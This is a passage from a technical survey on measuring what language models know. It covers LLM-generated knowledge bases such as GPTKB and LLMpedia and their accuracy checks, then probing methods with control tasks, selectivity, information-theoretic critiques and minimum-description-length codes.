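Even the student trained on unfiltered triples outscored GPT-3, which had generated them. West and colleagues suggest that generating the triples and training on them filtered out some of GPT-3's mistakes, and that the student may have benefited from specializing in one kind of knowledge. They leave both ideas to later research. The student may also have learned to give safe, general answers, which raters tend to accept. The test didn't measure how varied its answers were.

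The paper describes the student as 100 times smaller than its teacher, but the teacher in that comparison is the version of GPT-3 that generated the events. Curie, a much smaller model, generated the inferences.

### What the raters' approval shows

A triple counted as acceptable if most raters thought it was at least sometimes true or likely. "X takes care of a monkey, so X seems kind" easily meets that standard, but it isn't a fact in the way that "Microsoft developed DirectX" is. GPT-3 could have composed it from a general association between caring for animals and kindness. The 5.1 million acceptable triples therefore show that GPT-3 can produce many plausible statements, but not that it had stored each one.

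Raters also disagreed fairly often. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41, usually described as moderate. Chance agreement is high here, since two raters who each accepted 80 percent of triples at random would agree 68 percent of the time. Because the critic learned from similar judgements, the 96.4 percent acceptance rate partly measures how well it predicts what raters will accept. Errors that most raters miss will pass both the critic and the human evaluation.

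The prompts and the sampling method also influence what the collection contains. GPT-3 drew each token only from the most probable ones that together made up 90 percent of the probability, so unusual continuations were less likely. The effect of the prompts is clearest in the relation for how X feels. Its triples rose from 62,000 in ATOMIC to 1.03 million, while its distinct inferences fell from 12,000 to 2,000. Each inference therefore occurs about 500 times on average, compared with five in ATOMIC. Nine of the ten examples in the published prompt for this relation describe the feeling in a single word, such as "loved" or "tired", and GPT-3 probably copied that format. Distinct inferences also fell for how others see X, from 11,000 to 8,000, but at least doubled for the other five relations.

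West and colleagues report that the collection as a whole is more diverse than ATOMIC, with 5.2 million unique words against 1.5 million. But these figures match the number of distinct inferences multiplied by their average length, so they seem to count every word in those inferences, including repeats. Another of their measures removes inferences that closely resemble others for the same event and relation. By this measure, filtering raised the share of diverse triples from 68 to 80 percent. However, the measure can't detect the same feeling repeated across thousands of events, and the share could have risen just because filtering left fewer inferences for each event.

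### Filtering by the model's own confidence

For encyclopedic facts, a model's confidence can replace a trained critic. In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) sorted GPT-3's answers by the probability of their first token and used known facts to choose a cutoff for each relation. They then applied the cutoffs to samples of Wikidata entries with missing facts and had people check 800 of the confident answers. From this they estimated that GPT-3 could add 27 million facts to Wikidata with 90 percent accuracy, at a cost of $168,000.

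Three relations account for 96 percent of those facts: the language of a written work, the languages a person speaks and a person's native language. Veseli and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 often inferred native languages from people's names, the same shortcut that inflated BERT's scores on LAMA. The method was much less reliable for other relations. Only 24 percent of the confident answers about owners and 14 percent of those about capitals were right. The overall figure of 90 percent is therefore weak evidence of the method's reliability on facts that can't be guessed from a name.

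### Extracting whole knowledge bases

The GPTKB crawls start with the entity Vannevar Bush and then query the model about each new entity in its answers. They also use no fixed list of relations.

| Collection | Source model | Triples | Judged true | Judged false | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 31% | 7% | $3,500 |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 75.5% | 19.5% | $14,136 |
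| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 92.8% | 0.5% | $6,992 |

The accuracy figures come from automated checks of 1,000 random triples against web pages. Most triples not counted as accurate were rated "plausible", meaning that the pages fitted the claim without confirming it. For the first GPTKB, these made up 61 percent of the sample, so the collection's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 31 to 92 percent. People checked smaller samples of the two later collections, and judged 75 percent of 100 triples true in the 2025 version (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *GPTKB v1.5*) and 94.5 percent of 200 true in the 2026 version (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*).

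Stronger models seem to produce more accurate triples. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* checked three models' triples against web pages, using sets of about 20,000 entities, and confirmed 38 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 69 percent for Llama 3.1 70B and 78 percent for GPT-4o. But the rise in accuracy from 75.5 to 92.8 percent between the last two versions of GPTKB has another cause. For the 2026 version, the judge also received a short description of each triple's subject. Hu and colleagues found that without the description, the judge rated only 80 percent true and 7.7 percent false. The description makes the check fairer, since a bare name can be ambiguous, but it makes the two versions hard to compare.

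The main improvement in GPTKB 2.0 is that it uses descriptions to distinguish entities with the same name. When "Munich" appears as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, the software retrieves the five entities with the most similar names and gives a model their descriptions along with the new triple. If the only Munich so far is a city, the model can identify this one as new, and it writes a description of the film. The software then includes that description in the prompt for facts about the film. A second check compares the descriptions of entities with identical names, which matters for names like "Faculty of Law", shared by 309 entities.

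Merging different names for the same entity reduces the number of eurozone members in the collection from 365 to 30. The correct number is 21, and the excess comes partly from treating countries and their governments as separate members. In a manual check, 9 of 100 alternative names were attached to the wrong entity.

The sizes of these collections are a limited measure of how much the models know. Both earlier crawls stopped ten links from Vannevar Bush, so their totals depend on that cutoff. The number of triples per entity is also influenced by the prompt, which states that very popular subjects may have 50 to 100 facts or more and less popular ones only 5 or 10. In the first GPTKB, 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50. These counts seem to reflect the numbers in the prompt more than how much GPT-4o-mini knows about each entity.

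Choosing a model involves a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. In a test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5-nano's triples were slightly more accurate than GPT-5.1's (86.5 versus 83.5 percent true), but it typically produced only 8 triples per entity, compared with 47 for GPT-5.1. They chose GPT-5.1 for its much greater coverage.

### Claims that no source can check

These collections are appealing partly because they contain things existing databases lack. About 37 percent of the entities in GPTKB 2.0 are not in Wikidata. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) finds that the content of GPTKB v1.5 also differs from existing knowledge bases in its focus and biases. However, this content is harder to check when other sources cover the subject less.

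Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had the same problem in *LLMpedia*, with articles instead of triples. They had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, following links from each article to new subjects. In a random sample of 1,000 subjects, 567 had a Wikipedia page. Wikipedia supported 68.4 percent of the claims in the articles on those 567 subjects, contradicted 1.2 percent and didn't settle the other 30.5 percent. The supported share fell from 94 percent for subjects one link from the start to 56 percent for subjects six links away, while the unsettled share rose from 4 to 43 percent and contradictions never exceeded 2 percent.

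Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't generate more false claims about obscure subjects, and that the evidence doesn't cover what the model has stored about them. That is possible, but invented details about an obscure person would produce the same pattern, because Wikipedia rarely contains a sentence that contradicts them. If the verdicts based on Wikipedia are correct, anywhere from 1.2 to about 32 percent of the claims in the random sample could be false.

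### Whether repeated runs agree

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* repeated small crawls with GPT-4.1-mini, ten times each, on ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, an index of German companies. The temperature was zero, which is meant to remove randomness. The number of entities was fairly steady, with an average of 1,670 for Babylon and a standard deviation of 202. The entities themselves varied more. The paper measures the overlap between two runs $A$ and $B$ as

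$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

which averaged 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the sitcom and 0.51 for the index. If two runs are equally large, the share of one run's entities that also appear in the other is $2J/(1+J)$, or about 50, 58 and 68 percent.

The paper concludes that the extracted knowledge is consistent but variably expressed, but based on its own figures, wording seems to explain only a small part of the difference between runs. Counting very similar names as matches raises the shares only to 58, 61 and 69 percent, although the strict similarity threshold may miss some paraphrases. Most of the unmatched entities were probably absent from the other run under any name. A crawl can reach an entity only through another one, so a run that omits a single link can lose everything beyond that link. For example, the Celestial Bull had seven triples in two of the ten Babylon runs and none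 in the other eight.

Starting from a different entity or raising the temperature to 1 made little difference, but the number of entities varied widely with the prompt's language, from 412 in Turkish to 11,759 in Italian, where the researchers had to stop the crawl after 96 hours. Some models also failed to finish in English. Llama 4 Scout produced 2.5 million triples about Babylon, most of them invented or off topic, before the researchers stopped it. GPT-4.1-mini finished with about 11,700 triples.

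Repetition can be another filter. The final versions of the three small collections keep only triples that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. When the researchers intersected three Babylon runs and compared the result with the intersection of three others, 75 percent of the entities matched, compared with 58 percent between single runs. But they didn't test accuracy, and a model can repeat the same mistake in every run.

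This variation between runs also affects comparisons between models. Saeed and Razniewski started three models from the same entity and compared the first 120,000 subjects from each. Only 20,417 subjects, 17 percent of each list, appeared in all three. They attribute this low overlap to real differences in knowledge. In the Babylon crawls, though, three runs of the same model shared only 564 to 689 entities, or 34 to 41 percent of an average run. The models therefore seem to differ by more than chance, but much of the mismatch could arise even if they stored the same knowledge.

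A fact that is missing from a collection may still be in the model. Of the 318,000 triples in the first GPTKB that name someone's spouse, only 8,000 have a matching triple in the other direction. GPT-4o-mini may be unable to produce some of the missing triples because it can't recall those facts in reverse. In other cases, the crawl may never have reached the spouse, or the model may have listed ten other facts and stopped. The only way to find out is to ask the model directly who the spouse is married to.

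## Training a probe and testing it with a control task

Prompts and bulk generation both collect what a model writes, whereas a probe uses its hidden states. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to test how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe's own training. They used these tasks to study grammar, where correct labels are plentiful, and applying them to facts takes some care.

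### From hidden states to predictions

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states reveal each word's part of speech. The researcher runs sentences through the model, saves the hidden state $h_i$ of each word, and pairs it with the correct tag, such as "noun" or "verb". The researcher then trains a probe to predict the tag from the hidden state, leaving the model itself unchanged, and scores the probe on new sentences.

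A linear probe computes

$$p(y_i)=\mathrm{softmax}(Ah_i+b),$$

where the matrix $A$ has one row per tag. Each tag's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, plus a constant. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, adds a hidden layer (constants omitted):

$$p(y_i)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,g(W_1h_i)\big).$$

The function $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe respond to combinations of features that a weighted sum can't capture.

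Hewitt and Liang tested linear and MLP probes on ELMo, whose hidden states have 1,024 numbers per word at each layer. For their 45 part-of-speech tags, a linear probe has about 46,000 parameters. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units has about 1.07 million, enough to store a lot about English vocabulary. If a probe can easily identify the word from its hidden state, it can learn from the labelled examples that "the" is a determiner and "dog" is usually a noun, even if the model doesn't represent parts of speech. Testing on new sentences doesn't reveal this, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

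### Random labels that stay with the word

The control task measures how well a probe can memorize labels for individual words. It takes four steps:

1. Keep the same sentences, hidden states and set of tags.
2. Draw one random tag for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary. Hewitt and Liang drew tags in proportion to their real frequency, so common tags stayed common.
3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
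4. Train a new probe with the same design and settings on these labels, and score it on the held-out sentences.

For the sentence "They love old love songs", the labels might be:

| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| They | pronoun | adverb |
| love | verb | number |
| old | adjective | verb |
| love | noun | number |
| songs | plural noun | adjective |

The control task always tags "love" as "number", although the word's real tag depends on its context. Nothing in ELMo's training connects "love" with that tag, so the probe has to memorize the pairing. The probe can only guess the tags of words that were missing from its training sentences, which limits its score on the control task. If 5 percent of the test words are new and the probe guesses a tenth of those correctly, the best possible score is 95.5 percent.

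Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

### Similar accuracy, different selectivity

These are the results on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
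| MLP, two layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| MLP, one layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the one-layer MLP are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the MLP is 21.6 points better at memorizing random tags. The MLP's 97.3 percent accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe also memorizes quite well, getting 71.2 percent of the control tags right.

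The control task shows how much a probe can memorize, but a probe that can memorize a lot may still have used something else on the real task. A selectivity of 26.0 therefore doesn't mean that 26 points of the accuracy come from ELMo and the rest from memorization.

Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 was one of the remedies that worked, raising selectivity by 12.1 points while lowering accuracy by 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also helped with parts of speech, probably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to learn thousands of arbitrary pairings. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, helped too, although its strength had to be tuned.

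Dropout, the most popular method of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity. It randomly sets some of the numbers in a network to zero during training, and at a rate of 40 percent it lowered the one-layer MLP's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps, made little difference on part-of-speech tagging. Researchers normally use both methods to stop a network from doing well on its training data but badly on new data. A probe that memorizes control tags does nearly as well on the test sentences, because the same words keep the same tags there, so these methods have little to correct.

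### Which layer represents parts of speech better

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes on both of ELMo's context-sensitive layers and on a network with random parameters that received the same word vectors as ELMo. The control scores here are accuracy minus selectivity.

| Hidden states from | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
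|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

On the real task, the first layer's probe is 0.6 points more accurate than the second layer's, which hardly improves on a random network. The second layer's hidden states also make individual words harder to recognize, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead comes from easier access to word identity. They don't prove this, but the result shows that such a lead is poor evidence of a better representation of grammar.

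### Dependency edges

Their second task was to find the word that each word depends on, as "dog" depends on "barked" in "The dog barked". The answer is a position in the sentence, so the control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The simplest probe here is bilinear and scores each possible parent $j$ of word $i$ with $h_j^{\top}Ah_i$.

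| Probe | Dependency edges | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, 40 percent dropout | 90.4% | 73.7% | 16.7 |
| MLP, one layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| MLP, one layer, weight decay | 90.5% | 84.3% | 6.2 |
| MLP, two layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

The paper's text gives 16.7 as the selectivity of the plain bilinear probe, but its table shows that this is the result with dropout. Dropout clearly helped the bilinear probe, so the case against dropout applies mainly to MLPs. Reducing the training data lowered accuracy on the real task too much to be useful.

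The one-layer MLP's negative selectivity doesn't mean ELMo contains no syntax. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) also reports negative selectivity in Pythia models for two related properties, the length of a dependency link and a word's depth in the sentence structure. Both depend heavily on context, while word identity is easy to read from the hidden states, so the control task is easier. Hewitt and Liang accept that an MLP may be better for dependencies, because a bilinear probe seems unable to extract some of the information. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes on the same task.

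### Whether to limit the probe at all

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much the hidden state $R$ reduces uncertainty about the tag $T$:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)\;\ge\;H(T)-H_q(T\mid R).$$

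$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone sees the hidden state, and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains according to probe $q$. Subtracting the second from the first gives a lower bound on the information the hidden state contains about the tag, because no probe can leave less uncertainty than the true value, $H(T\mid R)$. A better probe gives a tighter bound. For English, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits per word. The best probe on a multilingual version of BERT left 0.23 bits, so the hidden states contained at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe that left 0.50 bits would have shown only 3.11. On this view, a probe's learning the task is the same thing as its finding the structure in the hidden states.

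Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. A lookup table that stores each training word's tag and gives the most common tag for new words would solve it as well as possible. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favors probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP often mislabelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, and thought a less selective probe might combine features in misleading ways. Pimentel and colleagues reply that a better probe would make fewer such mistakes.

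BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different hidden states, so the sentence can in principle be recovered from them. The hidden states then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of English, whichever model it was attached to, and wouldn't help a researcher study a particular model. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion, but they grant that a model may make information easier to extract and recommend that future work define this ease more rigorously.

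That seems a good reason to limit the probe. An encrypted book contains the same information as the original, and only a reader with limited means of decrypting it can tell that one is easier to read. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes the limit explicit. The researcher picks a family of probes $\mathcal V$, such as all linear ones, and measures how much information about the label $Y$ that family can use:

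$$I_{\mathcal V}(\text{hidden states}\to Y)-I_{\mathcal V}(\text{baseline}\to Y).$$

The baseline might be the word without its context. The result depends on the chosen family of probes, which researchers have to justify on other grounds. *Pareto Probing* (2020) compares accuracy across probes of different complexity instead of choosing a single limit on complexity. Description length combines a probe's accuracy and complexity in one number.

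Pimentel and colleagues support comparing a probe with a baseline, and they used fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, only 0.16 more than BERT, and BERT did better than fastText in just five of the 11 languages. Some of the differences were negative, which is impossible for the underlying information, so they must come from imperfect probes. The word alone nearly determines its part of speech, so this task is a weak test of what a model does with context. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concludes that controlling the labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, is equivalent to controlling the representations, as Pimentel and colleagues did, if the control is random.

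### A tuned prompt that did badly on the control task

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tried to probe GPT-2 without a separate classifier. They put trainable vectors in front of a sentence and had GPT-2 predict the label as its next token, much as OptiPrompt does for facts. They then compared this tuned prompt with two ordinary probes, using a control task and a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters.

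| Method | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity | Parts of speech, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned prompt | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% |
| MLP probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% |

Always giving the most common tag scores 12.58 percent. The tuned prompt scored barely higher than that on the random model, which suggests that it learns very little by itself. Yet it was the least selective of the three, as measured by the control task.

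Li and colleagues explain the conflict by noting that control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. When they ran the control task on the random GPT-2 instead of the trained one, the tuned prompt's accuracy fell from 74.48 to 7.66 percent and the MLP's from 69.58 to 45.71 percent. A trained model can make words easier to recognize even when their labels are random. Hewitt and Liang relied on the same effect when they compared ELMo's layers, so selectivity is still useful, but it is harder to interpret. Low selectivity can mean that the probe memorizes easily or that the hidden states make words easy to tell apart.

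The random model is also a biased test. Li and colleagues suggest that a tuned prompt, as with AutoPrompt, may fail on it only because the noise keeps the prompt from learning. A separate probe doesn't have this problem. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) uses two random versions, one that keeps the trained word vectors and one that resets those too, which at least shows how much a probe gets from the words alone. If a random model and a control task lead to different conclusions about a method, the report should include both results.

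### What a control task for facts looks like

Applied to facts, the argument from mutual information implies that any hidden state that preserves a name identifying one person also "contains" that person's birthplace, because the name determines it. A perfect probe could supply the birthplace from the name alone, even if the model had never learned it. To learn anything about the model, researchers have to keep the probe from supplying the facts itself.

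A control task should therefore attach its random labels to whatever the probe might memorize. If the worry is that a probe for correct answers has only learned which answers are usually right, the control draws "true" or "false" once for each answer:

| Question and answer | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of France: Paris | true | false |
| Capital of Italy: Paris | false | false |
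| Capital of Italy: Rome | true | true |
| Capital of France: Rome | false | true |

A high score on the control labels would show that the probe can recognize answers and memorize a label for each. Memorizing labels this way wouldn't help on the real task in this small example, because each answer is true once and false once. Balancing the data like this protects better than any control, but it is hard to do for large sets of facts.

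Many researchers shuffle the labels among all the examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), three-class probes reached accuracies of 0.82 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 0.91 on Qwen3.5-27B. With shuffled labels, they scored 0.34 and 0.33, about chance. The drop shows that the real labels follow a pattern, but it doesn't show whether the probe memorized anything. When each example has its own random label, nothing the probe memorizes applies to the test examples, so even a probe with unlimited memory would score at chance. Hewitt and Liang's control task instead gives every occurrence of a word the same random label, so a probe can memorize the labels in training and use them on the test examples.

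Shuffling is still useful for finding the real chance level. Researchers often train one probe per layer and report the best score, which can be high by luck because there are many layers to choose from. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish language models, repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. With only 84 examples per comparison, the best layer's probe scored at least 0.72 to 0.74 in the top 5 percent of shuffles, depending on the model. A score of 0.70 on the real data would not pass this test, even though it is well above the nominal chance level of 0.5.

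A control task can show that a high probe score is not evidence of stored knowledge. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether an MLP could recover the colours of objects from the hidden states of six models, counting a prediction as correct if the right word was among the top ten. All six models would have passed without the control, but on one Llama model the probe scored 0.824 and the control scored 0.882. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by ranking colour words highest for every object.

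### Countries and their borders

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained a probe to predict whether two countries share a border. They put each country's name into three plain sentences such as "She moved to X" and trained an MLP with 100 hidden units on the hidden states for the name. The probe was right 81 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the language model. With shuffled labels it scored about 50 percent, which gives a selectivity of 30 to 37 points.

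These values aren't comparable to the MLP's 4.5 on ELMo, although they look much better. Liétard and colleagues shuffled the labels pair by pair, so memorizing the control labels wouldn't help a probe on the test. A stricter control would give each country another country's place on the map. If France took Japan's place and Spain took Brazil's, France and Spain would count as neighbours only if Japan and Brazil were. This false map has the same structure as the real one, so a probe that can memorize countries could learn part of it.

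They also had the probes predict coordinates, for which accuracy doesn't work as a measure. Instead they calculated

$$\text{error reduction}=1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}.$$

MLP probes reduced the error in predicting the locations of cities by 42 percent on GPT-2 and 59 percent on BERT-large. They did better on Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector, with a reduction of 67 percent. The predictions were typically 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres off, so the probes mostly found the right part of the world.

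### Keeping the same subjects out of training and test

The border probes used a random split of 80 percent training data and 20 percent test data. If France and Spain are a test pair, the training data can still contain France with Italy and Spain with Portugal. A probe could learn that Iceland never has a land border and that Russia often does, and answer from that without comparing the two countries in a pair. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) describes the same problem, called lexical memorization, in classifiers that decide whether one word is a kind of another, such as "cat" and "animal". These classifiers often learn only that "animal" is a typical name for a category.

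That work addresses the problem by giving training and test data separate vocabularies. The data for choosing settings also needs its own vocabulary, because otherwise the choice favors settings that help the probe memorize. When the examples are pairs, this separation leaves many of them unused. The 249 countries and territories in the border study form 30,876 possible pairs. Holding out 50 countries would leave 19,701 pairs for training and 1,225 for testing, but exclude the 9,950 pairs that mix the two groups.

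Overlap between subjects can make a large difference. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether a model has answered a question about a scientist correctly. Their data has several questions about each scientist. They measured AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a correct answer higher than an incorrect one.

| Model | No person in both training and test | Questions split at random |
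|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Mistral | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Qwen | 0.713 | 0.863 |

Some of the difference may arise because the first column averages over five splits of the data and the second uses single splits. But a probe that memorized people would produce this pattern. When Tong and colleagues trained a similar probe on scientists and tested it on athletes, musicians and buildings, it scored 0.677 on Llama, far below the 0.904 it scored with the random split.

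A bad split can also lower the score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses examples that come in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. A random split often puts one member of a pair in training and the other in the test, so the probe gives the test example the wrong label, the one it learned from the training example. Accuracy at one layer was 24.4 percent, well below chance, and rose to 56 percent when the split kept each pair together.

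Gekhman and colleagues took this precaution when they trained probes to recognize correct answers. They used 2,000 training questions, 500 for each of four relations, after removing any that shared a fact with the test set. Halving the number of questions hardly changed the result. But separate subjects don't remove every shortcut, as Zhong and colleagues showed for prompts, because facts can still be guessed from names and common answers.

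A control task that gives each subject a random label is useful only if some subjects appear in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, nothing the probe learns from those labels applies to the test set, so it will score near chance whatever its capacity. Assigning random labels to answers remains useful as long as the same answers occur in both sets.

### Selectivity in recent work

Barez and colleagues recommend reporting a control-task baseline with every probe, using the simplest probe that works, and repeating the experiment with different random seeds and data splits. Some researchers think the usual control doesn't suit their task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies counting letters in words, argues that recognizing a word doesn't help a probe count its characters, and relies on a single linear layer to prevent memorization. This argument is reasonable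 if the test words are new to the probe, but a probe that has seen a word in training could memorize its count like any other label.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted the control to their problem. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason through questions step by step and saved the hidden state of every token. They copied each state into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the copied state.

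A probe could predict correctness from a state's position in the reasoning, because earlier states lead to correct answers more often than later ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test for this shortcut. The first gives all states at the same position a single random label, so a probe can solve it only by working out the position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. They kept all the states from one question in the same data split.

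| Average over 25 reasoning tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Selectivity, one random label per position | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, labels shuffled within each position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The probes therefore use much more than position. The weakest result was for Qwen on a set of cause-and-effect questions, where the probe scored 0.524, close to chance, with selectivities of −0.021 and 0.042. Even there, the hidden states held useful information. Qwen got 56 percent of these questions right when it answered directly, and 86 percent when Mehrafarin and Konstas adjusted its hidden state using each question's own successful and failed states. This method can't be used to answer new questions, because it needs the answer key to tell the successful states from the failed ones. But the result shows why a probe that fails across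 questions is weak evidence that the information is missing.

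## Measuring how much effort a probe needs: description length

Selectivity shows how easily a probe can memorize, but researchers still have to find a probe that balances accuracy and selectivity. To avoid tuning the probe by hand, Voita and Titov took a score from data compression that includes the probe's effort. This score, the description length, is the number of bits needed to send someone else the labels. Fewer bits are needed when the hidden states make a property easy to learn.

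The underlying principle is that the best explanation of data is the one that gives the shortest description of it. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) traces this principle to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen.

### Sending labels to someone who has the hidden states

Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_n$ of $n$ words. Only the sender has the labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, say the words' parts of speech, and wants to send them in as few bits as possible.

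If there are $K$ possible labels and the two can't predict anything, each label costs $\log_2 K$ bits, or two bits when there are four classes. Predictions make the message shorter, because the sender can use short codes for likely labels and long ones for unlikely labels. The best code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on a label to which the prediction gave probability $p$. That is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, about 0.15 bits at 0.9 and about 10 bits at 0.001. (Costs below one bit are possible because the code packs many labels together.) The whole message then takes

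$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid h_i)$$

bits. This sum is the log loss, which researchers already minimize when they train an ordinary probe. It depends on the probe's confidence as well as its accuracy. A probe that always gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and one that always gives it 0.6 are both 100 percent accurate, but their messages cost 0.15 and 0.74 bits per label.

The receiver also needs the trained probe to decode the message. If the bits needed to describe the probe were not counted, a probe that had memorized every label would shrink the message almost to zero. Voita and Titov therefore count these bits too, in two ways.

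### The variational code

The obvious method is to send the probe's parameters $\theta$ and then the labels:

$$L_{\text{two-part}}=L(\theta)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid h_i).$$

Sending every parameter at full precision would take far too many bits. Voita and Titov's main probe, an MLP with two layers of 1,000 units, has about 2.07 million parameters. At 32 bits each, they would take 66 million bits, while the 950,000 part-of-speech labels in their training data take about 5.2 million bits without any prediction.

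Most of that precision is unnecessary, since many parameters can change a little without affecting the predictions. The variational code replaces each parameter's exact value with a distribution $\beta$ that shows how precisely the value matters. Sender and receiver also agree in advance on a prior $\alpha$, a distribution of likely parameter values before any training. The code length is

$$L_{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)+\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[C(\theta)\big],$$

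where $C(\theta)$ is the number of bits that the labels take when the probe has parameters $\theta$, as in the two-part formula.

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe. It measures how far training has moved the parameters from the prior, so a parameter that stays at its prior adds no bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels using the probe. Training minimizes the sum, so it moves a parameter away from the prior only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the probe. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favors switching whole units off, so training also removes units the probe doesn't need.

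### The online code

The online code avoids sending parameters. The sender and receiver agree on the probe's design, its training procedure and its random seed. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any prediction, and both then train a probe on that block. Because they start from the same seed and use the same data, they get identical probes. The sender uses this probe to encode the second block, both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and so on. If $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and there are $S$ blocks, the total is

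$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

This example has 16 labels from four classes, in blocks of 4, 4 and 8. The figures in brackets are the probabilities the probe gives to the correct class.

| Block | No learning | Slow learning | Fast learning |
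|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 labels | 8 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Next 4 labels | 8 bits | 8 bits (0.25) | 4 bits (0.5) |
| Last 8 labels | 16 bits | 8 bits (0.5) | 1.2 bits (0.9) |
| Total | 32 bits | 24 bits | 13.2 bits |

Both probes improve, but the fast one improves after four examples and so saves bits on all later labels. The online code is therefore closely related to the learning curve, which plots a probe's loss against the number of training examples.

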